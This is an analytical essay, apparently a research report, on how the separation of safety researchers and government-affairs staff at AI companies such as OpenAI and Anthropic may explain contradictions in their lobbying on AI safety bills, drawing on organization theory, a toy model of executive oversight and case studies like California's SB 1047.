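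Suppose a biosecurity researcher at OpenAI thinks a state bill defines a dangerous incident badly, and the manager handling the bill disagrees. The researcher's objection would go up through Jain, Glaese and Chen to Altman. The manager's would go up through the head of state policy, Lehane and perhaps one or two others to Altman. In practice they would probably talk to each other, and the job notice calls for someone who can coordinate across departments. But if they could not agree, nobody below Altman, the chief executive of a company with about 4,500 employees, would have authority over both.

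The one possible exception is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In July 2026 he reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code, according to The Information. By November he had a larger role in managing the company's public image. According to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026), Hazelbaker, a former president of Uber who had earlier run its policy and communications, was to report to him as chief corporate affairs officer from early December. Lehane had been running communications since January. If Lehane and Chen both reported to Brockman, he would be their first shared manager, but there is no public sign that they do.

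Hazelbaker oversees reputation, the corporate brand, partnerships and the press, according to an OpenAI spokesperson whose remarks to Bloomberg are relayed in Constantin (2026), *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*. Ball's team, which works on catastrophic risk among other subjects, doesn't report to her or Lehane, but to Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026). By the end of 2026, at least three executives were responsible for parts of OpenAI's dealings with government and the public, and they could contradict one another even if no researcher were involved.

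Changes on the research side make contact even harder, because a lobbyist who knew in May whom to ask about a model's risks might have had to find someone else in August. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in the July reorganization, which Stan describes as the second in under two years to put safety under a research executive. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departures of Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

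The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides describe much the same division of work. Either way, a lobbyist who wants the company's overall view of catastrophic risk now has to go to Jain or collect it from several people.

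### Anthropic's exception

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, led its public policy for more than five years. He had been a technology journalist and then policy director at OpenAI. He was not a political operative or a safety researcher, but he had worked alongside AI researchers for years. As a co-founder, he also had more standing in the company than a newly hired lobbyist would.

Press reports in 2025 placed Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in Clark's policy division. The team tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and most companies would put it with the engineers. Anthropic called it a research team when announcing its 2026 reorganization. A policy division can employ researchers, so both descriptions could be correct, but the claim about where the team sat is based on the press reports.

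If those reports are right, Clark oversaw both the people who tested whether a model could help someone make a pathogen and the lobbyists who told senators about such risks. He could settle a disagreement between them without going to the chief executive. The lobbyists could also hear about test results early, and the testers could learn which questions legislators were asking.

Only part of Anthropic's safety research was arranged this way. Jan Leike has worked on alignment in a separate research team since 2024, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became responsible for carrying out the company's policy on dangerous models in October 2024. Neither worked under Clark, so most safety researchers still shared a manager with the lobbyists only at or near the top of the company.

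Anthropic reorganized on March 11, 2026. Clark became head of public benefit and took charge of a new research body, the Anthropic Institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* describes the institute as combining the Frontier Red Team with two other teams, one studying AI's effects on society and the other its effects on the economy. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the public policy team, which had tripled in size in 2025. Heck had worked on the National Security Council under Obama and then at the payments company Stripe, a career much like those of her counterparts at OpenAI.

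At Anthropic, the people who test models for dangerous abilities now work for Clark, and the people who lobby work for Heck. Unless Heck answers to Clark, which is not clear from public statements, the lowest manager the two groups share is now one level higher. Anthropic has become more like OpenAI in this respect, although Clark is a co-founder with long experience of lobbying and could easily contact his former department.

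The old arrangement shows that a frontier developer can function with researchers and lobbyists under one person. It is weaker evidence that shared management changes a company's politics. Anthropic has supported more safety laws than OpenAI, as we would expect if shared management mattered. But several of its founders had left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and those concerns could have produced both the structure and the positions. Even with Clark in charge, Anthropic did not support every strict bill. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove some of the strongest parts of SB 1047, and it later gave the bill guarded approval.

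The reorganization allows a rough test: Anthropic's positions should drift away from its researchers' views in the years after March 2026 if the common manager matters most, and stay where they were if the founders' views do. Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 that spring, but this is weak evidence because it came so soon after the reorganization and the company had supported similar laws before.

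### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The larger companies follow OpenAI's pattern, but their departments are even further apart. At Google, Kent Walker, a former federal prosecutor, was president of global affairs as of 2025 and reported to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Most of the company's safety researchers work at Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, who also reports to Pichai. Google DeepMind has some policy staff of its own, but Google's main lobbying department is outside DeepMind.

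Meta's last two heads of global affairs were Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, and Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. Kaplan replaced Clegg in January 2025, and Alexandr Wang has led Meta's main AI laboratory since the middle of that year. Kaplan and Wang have both answered to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

Microsoft is a partial exception. Its president, Brad Smith, came from law rather than politics, and he often represents the company before Congress himself. His legal and corporate affairs department has included the Office of Responsible AI, which writes Microsoft's internal rules for AI products and reviews the products. The people who help decide how Microsoft should use AI and those who lobby about AI laws could therefore share a manager below the chief executive. But Microsoft's technical researchers work in other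 divisions.

At Google and Microsoft, the first manager shared by lobbyists and safety researchers runs a company with many products. Google's Sundar Pichai has to think about search, advertising, phones and antitrust cases, so he is less likely than the head of a smaller AI developer to notice that a letter on a state bill conflicts with a safety paper. The separation between departments probably matters more in such companies, even where the number of management levels is about the same.

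### Staff who do not work on frontier risk

Much of policy departments' work has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In March 2025 Lehane went to the White House to discuss a list of OpenAI's priorities. The list covered the preemption of state AI laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, which cites Axios. Stanciuc reports that in a November 2026 memo Lehane warned politicians against a moratorium on data centers, comparing it to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. In March 2026 The Information published a chart of the lawyers preparing for antitrust cases over Microsoft's cloud business at the company.

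A policy department may therefore have only a few people who handle frontier risk, and they may think more like the researchers than like their colleagues who work on copyright or energy. The OpenAI table gives this some support. Of the ten people in it, only Ball's stated subjects include catastrophic risk in general, though MacLellan's work on cyber defense overlaps with it.

But a small group of specialists does not necessarily decide the company's position. Federal preemption can relieve a company of state laws on privacy, copyright and child safety as well as state requirements for safety audits. A specialist who wanted to keep a state's audit requirement could lose the argument to three colleagues who wanted all the state laws gone. The decisive disagreement would then be within government affairs, and moving the researchers closer to the lobbyists would not resolve it unless the researchers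 also had a say in the final decision.

Specialists may also be absent when a company sets its position. Niedermeyer of Global Affairs testified in Illinois in April 2026, three months before Ball started.

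## How separate departments could produce contradictory positions

Suppose an AI company publishes a paper warning that its next model could help someone start a pandemic. A month later, one of its lobbyists testifies against a bill that would make developers test for that danger before releasing a model. Sociologists and economists have described several ways an organization can contradict itself like this, some intentional and some not.

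### Four terms applied to one company

Organizational separation describes only the company's structure, so the term would fit just as well if the lobbyist had testified for the bill.

Decoupling is a lasting mismatch between what an organization professes and what it does, sustained by keeping the two apart. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often set up departments and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Because close inspection would expose the gap between the official structure and the daily work, managers inspect little, state goals vaguely and leave professionals to settle problems among themselves, while outsiders take the results on trust. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates.

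The company in the example would be decoupled if it went on publishing warnings and opposing safety bills for years while nobody inside compared the two. A single piece of testimony, withdrawn a week later, would only be a mistake. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling helped an organization by reducing internal disputes and attracting support from a wider range of outsiders. Here the warnings would reassure people who worry about AI, while the testimony would please people who worry about regulation. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, since the staff could be sincere. But their theory was about official structure and daily work, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover research papers and lobbying. It fits best where a company created its safety team or framework partly because governments expected one.

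In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which they consider more common today. An organization with the second kind of gap does what it promised, but nobody can tell whether this serves its purpose. The AI company might support a law requiring safety reports and then publish every report on time, without evidence that the reports make a pandemic less likely. Putting lobbyists and researchers under one manager would not close that gap. Bromley and Powell associate it with increasingly complex internal structures and perpetual reform. OpenAI's repeated reorganizations of its safety teams look a little like perpetual reform, though a company growing so fast would probably reorganize often anyway.

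Delegation slack is the room an agent, such as a lobbyist, has to depart from what the principal, such as a chief executive, would choose. It would explain the testimony if the chief executive favored the bill, the lobbyist opposed it anyway, and the chief executive either did not notice or found correcting the lobbyist too much trouble.

A lobbyist can also change a client's position by persuasion, which is different from slack. *Lobbyists as Imperfect Agents* (Stephenson and Jackson 2010) describes how American carmakers came to support federal pollution standards in the 1960s after opposing them. The change apparently came from their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, who advised them that a federal statute would preempt emerging state laws. His clients knew what he was recommending and agreed to it. If a lobbyist persuades a chief executive that federal preemption of state AI laws would be good for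 the company, the resulting position belongs to the chief executive too.

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that when organizations depend on groups whose demands no single action could satisfy, they satisfy some demands in talk and others in action. He called this "organized hypocrisy," though he did not mean the term mainly as an accusation. The talk can make the contrary action easier, because it calms people who would otherwise object. In the example, the paper would satisfy those who want the company to take the danger seriously, and the testimony would satisfy investors who want a quick release. The company could end up doing both without anyone having planned it.

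Several of these terms can describe the same company. They differ most in what they imply about the chief executive. A chief executive who has lost control through delegation slack would want to correct the testimony once they heard about it, while one who benefits from organized hypocrisy has a reason to leave both the paper and the testimony unchanged.

### How conflicting goals survive inside a company

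Richard Cyert and James March explained in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) why a company may never resolve such a conflict. They treated a firm as a coalition of people with different goals, and argued that its departments usually reach only a "quasi-resolution" of their conflicts. Each department solves the problems in its own area, and managers accept results that are good enough for everyone concerned and deal with goals one at a time. For example, a factory under pressure both to please customers and to keep production steady may do one and then the other, without ever deciding which matters more.

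An AI company's managers might approve the pandemic paper in February because a new model is about to come out, and the testimony in March because a committee has scheduled a hearing. Each decision can look reasonable at the time. The conflict appears only when someone has to deal with both at once, for instance when a senator reads the paper aloud to the lobbyist.

In *Business Is Not an Interest Group*, Hart (2003) recommends Cyert and March's theory for studying corporate politics over economists' usual assumption that a firm acts like one rational person, partly because companies generally survive their poor decisions, so competition does not force them to be consistent. An AI developer whose models sell well could contradict itself in state legislatures for years without losing customers over it.

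Organizations seem to contradict themselves both by accident and on purpose. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies that had all adopted social responsibility policies, such as ethical codes. They grouped companies of similar size in the same industry, and each group included at least one that had put its policies into practice and at least one that had done so poorly or unevenly. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union officials. They then looked for combinations of conditions shared by companies with the same outcome.

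Three companies had deliberately neglected their policies. Outsiders couldn't easily see what these companies did, and their managers valued social responsibility mostly as a way to reduce risks and costs. In all three, the staff responsible for these policies worked in communications or corporate relations. A manager at one company summed up its attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better."

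In three other companies, headquarters apparently meant what it said about social responsibility. But managers disagreed about what it required, outsiders made conflicting demands, and local managers worked out their own answers. An AI company could come to take contradictory positions in the same way if its leaders told the lobbyists to support "sensible regulation" and the manager for each state decided what that meant.

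Managers disagreed among themselves in both groups, so we can't infer from disagreement between an AI company's departments whether its contradictions are deliberate. The two patterns also cover only somewhat more than half of the decoupling that Crilly and colleagues found, and their study was about how companies ran their operations, not how they lobbied.

### The argument from separation

The claim that separation explains AI companies' politics can be set out as an argument:

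1. A distinct unit runs the company's lobbying.
2. The people in that unit differ from the company's leaders in what they know, what they stand to gain or what they believe.
3. Executives do not closely check the unit's positions.
4. Therefore, the unit's positions diverge from what the company professes.

The argument's premises show at most that the lobbying may diverge from what the executives *want*. Its conclusion is about what the company *professes*, so it also needs the premise that the executives mean what the company professes. Each of the four premises is open to a serious objection.

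#### Does the lobbying unit choose its positions?

Every large frontier developer has a government-affairs department, so the first premise seems true. But lobbyists may deliver a position they did not choose. Hart observes that such departments typically report to corporate headquarters, where executives control their budgets and can fire their managers. In large companies, positions usually come from what practitioners call a "conversation" among several departments. The lawyers might reject a liability clause, and the finance staff might object to the cost of audits, before a lobbyist speaks publicly.

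Outsiders rarely hear this conversation. A multinational executive who had also held senior US government posts told Hart that politics at headquarters was as byzantine as Washington's, except that "there's no Washington Post to tell you what's going on."

#### Do the differences push toward weaker rules?

Stephenson and Jackson give several reasons why a lobbyist's interests may differ from an employer's. Lobbyists depend on their expertise and reputation, and some laws would make their expertise less valuable. They have political views of their own, and they want to stay on good terms with officials and other lobbyists. They also have an incentive to pursue successes that the employer can easily see. A lobbyist at an AI company might therefore prefer defeating a bill, which everyone at headquarters would notice, to spending months on an amendment that only the biosecurity researchers would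 appreciate. Stephenson and Jackson think that lobbyists seldom betray their clients knowingly, and more often persuade themselves that their own preferences are also good for the client.

Differences in knowledge matter too. Rising health costs burdened many American companies in the early 1990s, but these companies reacted differently to national health reform. Martin (1995) concluded in *Nature or Nurture?* that economic interests alone could not explain the variation. In-house policy expertise, participation in policy groups and the legacy of earlier policies also helped to shape a company's preferences.

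Martin later interviewed human resource managers, many of whom had learned the details of health insurance rules through their daily work. According to Hart, companies with such experts better predicted what a proposed law would do and whether it would pass. They were also more likely to depart from the conservative position that dominated in business. In the early 1980s the Washington Business Group on Health, where benefits managers often represented their companies, opposed the Reagan administration's attempts to deregulate health care, according to The American Prospect.

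This is the best evidence that bringing experts into a company's political decisions can change its positions, but it applies only partly to AI companies. Companies that already leaned toward reform may have been more willing to hire experts, and large companies can afford both experts and generous insurance. The experts' advice was also good for business, which a safety researcher's may not be. A benefits manager who favored health reform was offering to relieve the employer of a growing cost, whereas a researcher who favors a ban on releasing dangerous models is asking the employer to accept a cost.

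A harder problem for the second premise is that lobbyists who differ from their employers don't always favor weaker rules. Former officials may come to see an issue as the government does, and Hart notes that company representatives who do so are said to be "going native". Lobbyists can also gain from complicated regulation, because it makes their skills more valuable. If delegation slack were the whole explanation, we would expect some AI lobbyists to favor stricter rules than the executives they work for. But in the contradictions that critics complain about, the lobbyists favor weaker rules, which also serve the companies' commercial interests.

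This pattern counts against the argument, but not decisively. Critics have little reason to publicize a lobbyist who is too strict. And lobbyists who learned to lobby by fighting regulation at other technology companies could all have brought the same habit. Stephenson and Jackson suspect something similar in finance. In the 1990s the US Treasury proposed a council to settle disputes among financial regulators, and nearly every financial lobbying group opposed it, saying it would harm its clients. Many of those clients had opposite interests, so the council could hardly have harmed them all. Stephenson and Jackson think it more likely that the lobbyists were reflexively steering their clients away from an unfamiliar arrangement.

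#### Do executives check?

The political scientist Rogan Kersh followed eleven business lobbyists at work, some of them companies' own Washington representatives. He concluded that "most clients know little of Washington activity and decisions" (Kersh 2002, quoted in Hart) and that the lobbyists could do as they pleased most of the time. They either kept their bosses uninformed or persuaded them that the lobbyists knew best. For an earlier article, Kersh asked a sample of industry executives for their top priorities in federal health policy. Stephenson and Jackson report that the most common answer was "Whatever our firm's lobbyists say they are."

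Eleven lobbyists are a small sample, and Hart considers it an open question whether the finding holds more widely. Most earlier scholars had concluded that lobbyists represent their employers faithfully. Interviews may be more likely than direct observation to lead to that conclusion, because lobbyists have good reason to say they are loyal. Even so, some large interview studies found a degree of independence. Nelson, Heinz and colleagues, in *Lawyers and the Structure of Influence in Washington*, drew on interviews with more than 800 Washington representatives and argued that the lawyers among them kept "a measure of independence and autonomy".

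Other researchers found that lobbyists gain more from shaping their employers' wishes than from defying them. Lee Drutman interviewed corporate lobbyists and examined companies' lobbying records for *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015). He found that companies that start lobbying tend to continue, partly because their lobbyists teach managers that politics matters and keep finding new issues to work on. *Lobbying the Client?* (Tyllström and Murray, 2019) combined interviews with ethnographic fieldwork and found that lobbyists working for corporate clients adapted their clients' political agendas and sometimes invented them. How independently these lobbyists dared to act depended partly on how long they had been in politics and how strong their convictions were. This may also apply to a department full of political veterans, such as OpenAI's, though the fieldwork concerned lobbyists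 hired from outside.

It isn't settled whether a company's own lobbyists have less freedom than outside lobbyists. Stephenson and Jackson expect that they have less, because employees' interests are closer to the company's and the company can monitor them more easily. But they acknowledge that Kersh found no such difference. In Kersh's sample, a lobbyist's freedom seemed to depend on the individual.

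All of this favors the third premise, but the disputed positions on AI were easy to see, which counts against it. Stephenson and Jackson point out that a client would usually notice an action in blatant conflict with its interests and could stop it. Testimony against a safety bill is public, reporters write about it, and researchers send the articles to their managers. Delegation slack is more likely in matters that executives can't easily see, such as the wording of an amendment or the effort a lobbyist puts into a bill the company officially supports.

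Hart reports that a company's positions are most likely to echo its chief executive's personal views when the chief executive has strong opinions and an interest in politics, particularly in small companies, family firms and founder-run firms. Co-founders lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They can't read every state bill, but they probably know where their companies stand on the few that make national news.

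#### Do executives mean what the company professes?

A public warning constrains a company far less than a binding law does. An executive might sign one out of real fear, to help recruit researchers who are afraid, or both. Even a sincere executive may drop a general belief in regulation when a particular bill becomes expensive. Hart describes the reverse, in which American executives often express disdain for government but frequently set that disdain aside when they want a specific benefit from it. A lobbyist who opposed the bill would then be carrying out the executive's real preference, and the contradiction would be between what the executive says and what the executive wants.

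### A toy model of checking

A small model shows when an executive would let a lobbyist's position stand. The numbers are arbitrary.

In a simple model, a company's position on a bill ranges from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules). The chief executive wants 6 and the lobbyist wants 3. The executive's loss is the square of the distance between the company's position and hers, so a large gap is much worse for her than a small one. If she doesn't intervene, the company takes the lobbyist's position and her loss is (6 − 3)² = 9.

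She can also check, which means finding out what the lobbyist is telling legislators, learning enough about the bill to judge it, and making him change course. Checking moves the company's position to 6 and reduces her loss from the gap from 9 to zero, but it takes time and attention. If she values that time and attention at 12, she is better off not checking, so the lobbyist's position stands even though she disagrees with it.

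Now suppose that some researchers who have read the bill protest, and send her a page explaining how the testimony conflicts with the company's own findings. They have done most of the checking for her, which cuts the cost to 4. She spends 4 to save 9, and the company moves to 6.

More generally, she checks whenever the cost is less than the square of the gap. The lobbyist can therefore move about 3.5 points away from her before she intervenes if the cost is 12, and 2 points if it is 4. In the second case, a lobbyist who foresees this will ask for 4 instead of 3, because she would correct a 3, while checking a 4 would save her no more than it costs. Lowering the cost of checking thus limits the slack but doesn't remove it.

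So far the executive has known how far the lobbyist has strayed, but in practice she may only suspect that he has. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to his pushing for 3, and assume he is otherwise pushing for 6, as she wishes. Her expected loss from not checking is then 9*p*. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 4, she checks only if *p* is greater than 4/9, or about 44%. If she appointed a trusted adviser as lobbyist and puts *p* at 20%, her expected loss is 1.8, and she won't check even after the researchers have made checking easier. For her to check, their protest must also make her doubt the lobbyist.

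An executive with very different preferences can produce the same outcome. Suppose she wanted 3 all along and the lobbyist was doing exactly what she asked. The researchers threaten to leave, and losing them would lower her payoff by 12. Moving to 6 would lower it by only (6 − 3)² = 9, so she gives way. The table compares the two executives.

| | Executive who wanted 6 | Executive who wanted 3 |
|---|---|---|
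| Reason for the original position of 3 | Checking cost too much | She chose it |
| What the researchers change | They cut the cost of checking from 12 to 4 | They threaten to leave, which would cost 12 |
| Her cost if the company stays at 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Her cost if the company moves to 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Final position | 6 | 6 |

A company that opposes a safety bill and then changes its position after a protest looks the same from outside whether its executive had chosen the original position or had not known about it. A reversal is therefore weak evidence about what the executive wanted. Suppose that 80% of executives who had not known about a position would reverse it after a protest, and that 60% of those who had chosen it would too. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing a reversal, raise the probability that the executive had not known from 50% to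 only about 57%.

Companies also change their positions for reasons unrelated to their staff. Hart notes that they do so more easily than interest groups, because business conditions change faster than the commitments of a group's members. A company may also publicly support a bill it dislikes once the bill looks certain to pass, hoping to influence the final text.

The model uses a single scale of strictness, which can't represent a choice between an audit requirement and a liability shield, and it leaves out the lawyers, investors and other executives who take part in real decisions. It is still useful for identifying what to look for besides the reversal itself.

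### Three tests for real cases

The two executives differ in what they knew and wanted before the protest. Outsiders can't observe what an executive wanted, but they can sometimes find evidence on three related questions. These questions apply to the positions that executives set themselves, to OpenAI's reversal on liability in Illinois, and to researchers' campaigns against their own companies' politics.

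#### Did the executives know beforehand?

If the chief executive approved the testimony, the leeway given to departments can't explain it. A signature, an internal message or an earlier public statement of the same position is good evidence of approval. It also matters when the executive learned of the testimony, because one who first read about it in a newspaper could not have approved it in advance.

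An executive can also know about a position without knowing that it conflicts with the company's research. She might agree to oppose "the Illinois bill" without knowing that it covers a danger her researchers described a month earlier. Separation would then be part of the explanation despite her approval, because nobody had told her about the conflict.

An executive's ignorance of what another department thinks can be deliberate. Meyer and Rowan list avoidance, discretion and overlooking as the practices by which people maintain confidence in an organization, and a busy executive can use all three. If a researcher had already offered her a memo on the bill and she never opened it, she could have checked with almost no effort, so her ignorance would look more like a choice and the separation of departments more like an excuse.

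Documents from before the controversy deserve more weight than executives' later statements. Hart warns that lobbyists' independence is hard to establish, because there are few written records and everyone involved prefers to describe the lobbyist as faithful. A public scandal can reverse that preference, since a chief executive whose company has embarrassed itself over a safety bill looks better if a lobbyist acted alone. The lobbyist may accept the blame to keep the job.

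#### Did the same person voice both positions?

When departments are separate, a researcher's warning may never reach a lobbyist. But separation is a poor explanation if the executive who signed the pandemic warning also testified against the bill, because that person already knew about the warning. In that case, we should ask how the executive reconciled the two.

The executive might have a good answer, such as a preference for a federal law of similar strength. Alternatively, different departments may have drafted the two texts, and the executive may have read neither closely. That would be decoupling even though both texts went through one person, and drafts or the staff's recollections might reveal it.

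The fact that different people voiced the positions is weak evidence that separate departments caused the contradiction. Nearly every company sends researchers to scientific conferences and lobbyists to hearings, including companies whose leaders have agreed on every word. Organized hypocrisy may even work better with two speakers, because each can believe what they say.

#### Did the position change on discovery, or only under pressure?

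An executive who discovers that a lobbyist has misrepresented her should want to correct the position at once, whereas one who chose the position will correct it only under pressure. To tell which happened, we need to know when the executive learned of the position, when the pressure began and when the company changed course. A correction made after she learned of the position but before anyone threatened to resign or a reporter called would be strong evidence of delegation slack, meaning that the lobbyist had departed from what she wanted. If the company kept its position for months after its leaders knew of it, and changed it the week the resignations started, they almost certainly supported the original position.

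Often the dates won't separate so neatly, because the executive may find out from a staff protest. In that case, the size of the change can help show what she wanted. In the toy model, an executive who wanted 6 moves to 6, while one who wanted 3 moves only as far as she must. If the researchers would stay for a 5, she stops there, with a loss of 4 instead of 9. A real company in her position might withdraw its testimony without supporting the bill, or support a weaker one.

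Later behavior is informative too. Once the researchers have calmed down, the executive who wanted 3 has a reason to drift back toward it on the same bill, and the executive who wanted 6 does not. But the second executive's lobbyist may stray again on the next bill, since it is harder to check on him without the protest. She therefore has a reason to change the procedure, for instance by requiring a researcher to read testimony on safety bills before anyone delivers it. An executive who got the testimony she asked for has no reason to make that change, except to make the original explanation look true.

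## Positions that executives set themselves

In most of the disputes over safety rules between 2023 and 2025, senior executives at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the main letters, wrote parts of them or defended the same position in person. This weakens the argument from separation, which assumes that executives leave lobbying to lobbyists. The clearest exception to their involvement is a federal bill that Anthropic's staff drafted in 2026, which its chief executive says he never read.

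### OpenAI in the Senate and in Europe

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had been asking European officials for much lighter treatment.

The European Union was then writing its AI Act, which puts its strictest obligations on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. Some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of their use. OpenAI argued that such models should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

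The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy a little. The OpenAI paper that TIME published was from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release and eight months before the hearing, so the company's lobbyists were not contradicting anything Altman had told the Senate.

But Altman soon made the European argument himself. In London, eight days after the hearing, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat two days later. Since he had talked of leaving Europe over the Act, he evidently knew his company's position on it.

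Altman could also argue that the two positions were consistent. In a company blog post that same week, he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed international inspections for future "superintelligence", but wanted companies to remain free to build models below a high capability threshold without licenses or audits. OpenAI's European paper concerned existing models, which the three presumably placed below that threshold.

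So the positions were compatible, although together they meant strict rules for products OpenAI did not yet sell and light rules for those it did. Sutskever, a co-author, was the company's chief scientist at the time, so it is hard to blame the position on lobbyists who had lost touch with researchers.

### OpenAI and the states

Kwon signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, and there are other signs that executives stood behind it. He thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, so the company had time to settle its view. He also cited a Washington Post article that Altman had published in July, though he cited it on sharing AI with allied countries, not on the bill.

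Lovely (2024) reports in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that OpenAI first avoided taking a public position, but that a spokeswoman criticized the bill in The New York Times a week before the letter. Altman therefore had a week to stop the letter and more than five weeks to withdraw it before Newsom's veto, but the company did not change course. He must at least have accepted the letter, though this doesn't prove that he approved the text in advance.

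The letter gives little sign that researchers contributed to it. Kwon quoted a letter by Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, on the danger that companies would leave California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter a day later. Kwon also cited an executive order, several federal bills and OpenAI's voluntary commitments, but no model tests, safety studies or experience with the company's own Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. We would expect these sources from people who spend their time with politicians, which fits the idea of separate departments, although researchers may still have commented on a draft.

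Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025 his public position moved closer to that of his lobbyists. That March, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules, and that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership.

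Altman's position in 2025 differed from the one he took in 2023, but it matched that of his company's lobbyists, so the separation between departments does not explain the inconsistency. He may have changed his mind about the risk or about regulation, or he may have adapted to a new administration that disliked AI rules.

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom with a related proposal (OpenAI, 2025). It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI presented its position as the one Altman had taken in Congress.

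OpenAI had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had signed the European code, so under its own proposal it would have satisfied California without doing anything new. The announcement does not mention SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill. That is formally correct, but the exemption would have left the bill with little effect on OpenAI. The proposal still had some substance, because the European code accompanies a binding law, whose early drafts OpenAI had tried to soften.

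Global Affairs later promoted stricter rules under the same leader. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Lehane and his team had been preparing proposals since August 2026, including mandatory safeguards, which Lehane called "speed limits", for the most powerful systems. He attributed the urgency to rapidly advancing capabilities. The column appeared two days before elections in which the Democrats were expected to win the House, so politics may also have mattered. Either way, the careers of OpenAI's lobbyists had not committed the department to opposing regulation.

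### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

Anthropic sent California two letters about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Judging by the signatures, the chief executive softened a hard line that a policy employee had taken. Hank Dempsey, the state and local policy lead, signed the July 23 letter, in which Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill without extensive amendments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed the August 21 letter, in which Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

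The signatures are misleading, because Amodei says he wrote most of the first letter too. He gave this account in a December 2026 post on X, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 describes in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He says he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, worked with Anthropic's lawyers to turn one into the formal amendments that the letter proposed, and later telephoned the governor.

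This recollection is more than two years old and comes from someone defending his record. But safety advocates had disliked the July letter, so he gained little by claiming it as his own.

The bill changed more than Anthropic's position did between the letters. In July, the company had asked legislators to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to stop the state from suing over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. It also wanted developers to have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no requirement for cloud companies to identify large customers. In return, it proposed that developers share liability for a catastrophe if weaknesses in their safety plans had contributed to it.

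Legislators accepted many of these requests, and Anthropic estimated that the bill ended up about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. In August, Amodei still objected to the reporting deadline, the whistleblower protections and the rules for cloud companies. In 2025, SB 53 set the reporting deadline at the 15 days Anthropic had requested.

Amodei now presents the July amendments partly as a way to save the bill. He had judged that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and the other large companies hated it. The letter itself gives a different but compatible reason, that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules.

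In its July letter, Anthropic drew on its technical experience to argue that the state should require internal safety policies but not prescribe their contents. It had by then applied its own policy to two product launches, and the first had exposed many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months refining the policy. OpenAI's letter contained nothing comparable. Anthropic used this experience to argue for weaker enforcement, so closer contact with technical work doesn't always lead a company to favor stricter rules.

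A researcher at a leading company, which Lovely does not name, wrote to him that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". If those colleagues worked at Anthropic, their disagreement was with Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before he co-founded the company. More contact with the lobbyists would not have resolved it.

OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's second letter are both dated August 21, and both discuss whether weapons risks are a federal matter. Kwon opposed the bill partly because he thought they were. Amodei conceded that federal regulation might be best in theory, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, since he expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. As far as the letters show, the companies disagreed because their executives judged Congress and the urgency of the problem differently.

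### Anthropic on New York's bill and SB 53

Anthropic's politics in 2025 showed unusually little separation between departments. In June, Jack Clark said the company had no official position on New York's RAISE Act, but he criticized the bill as too broad. He worried that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies.

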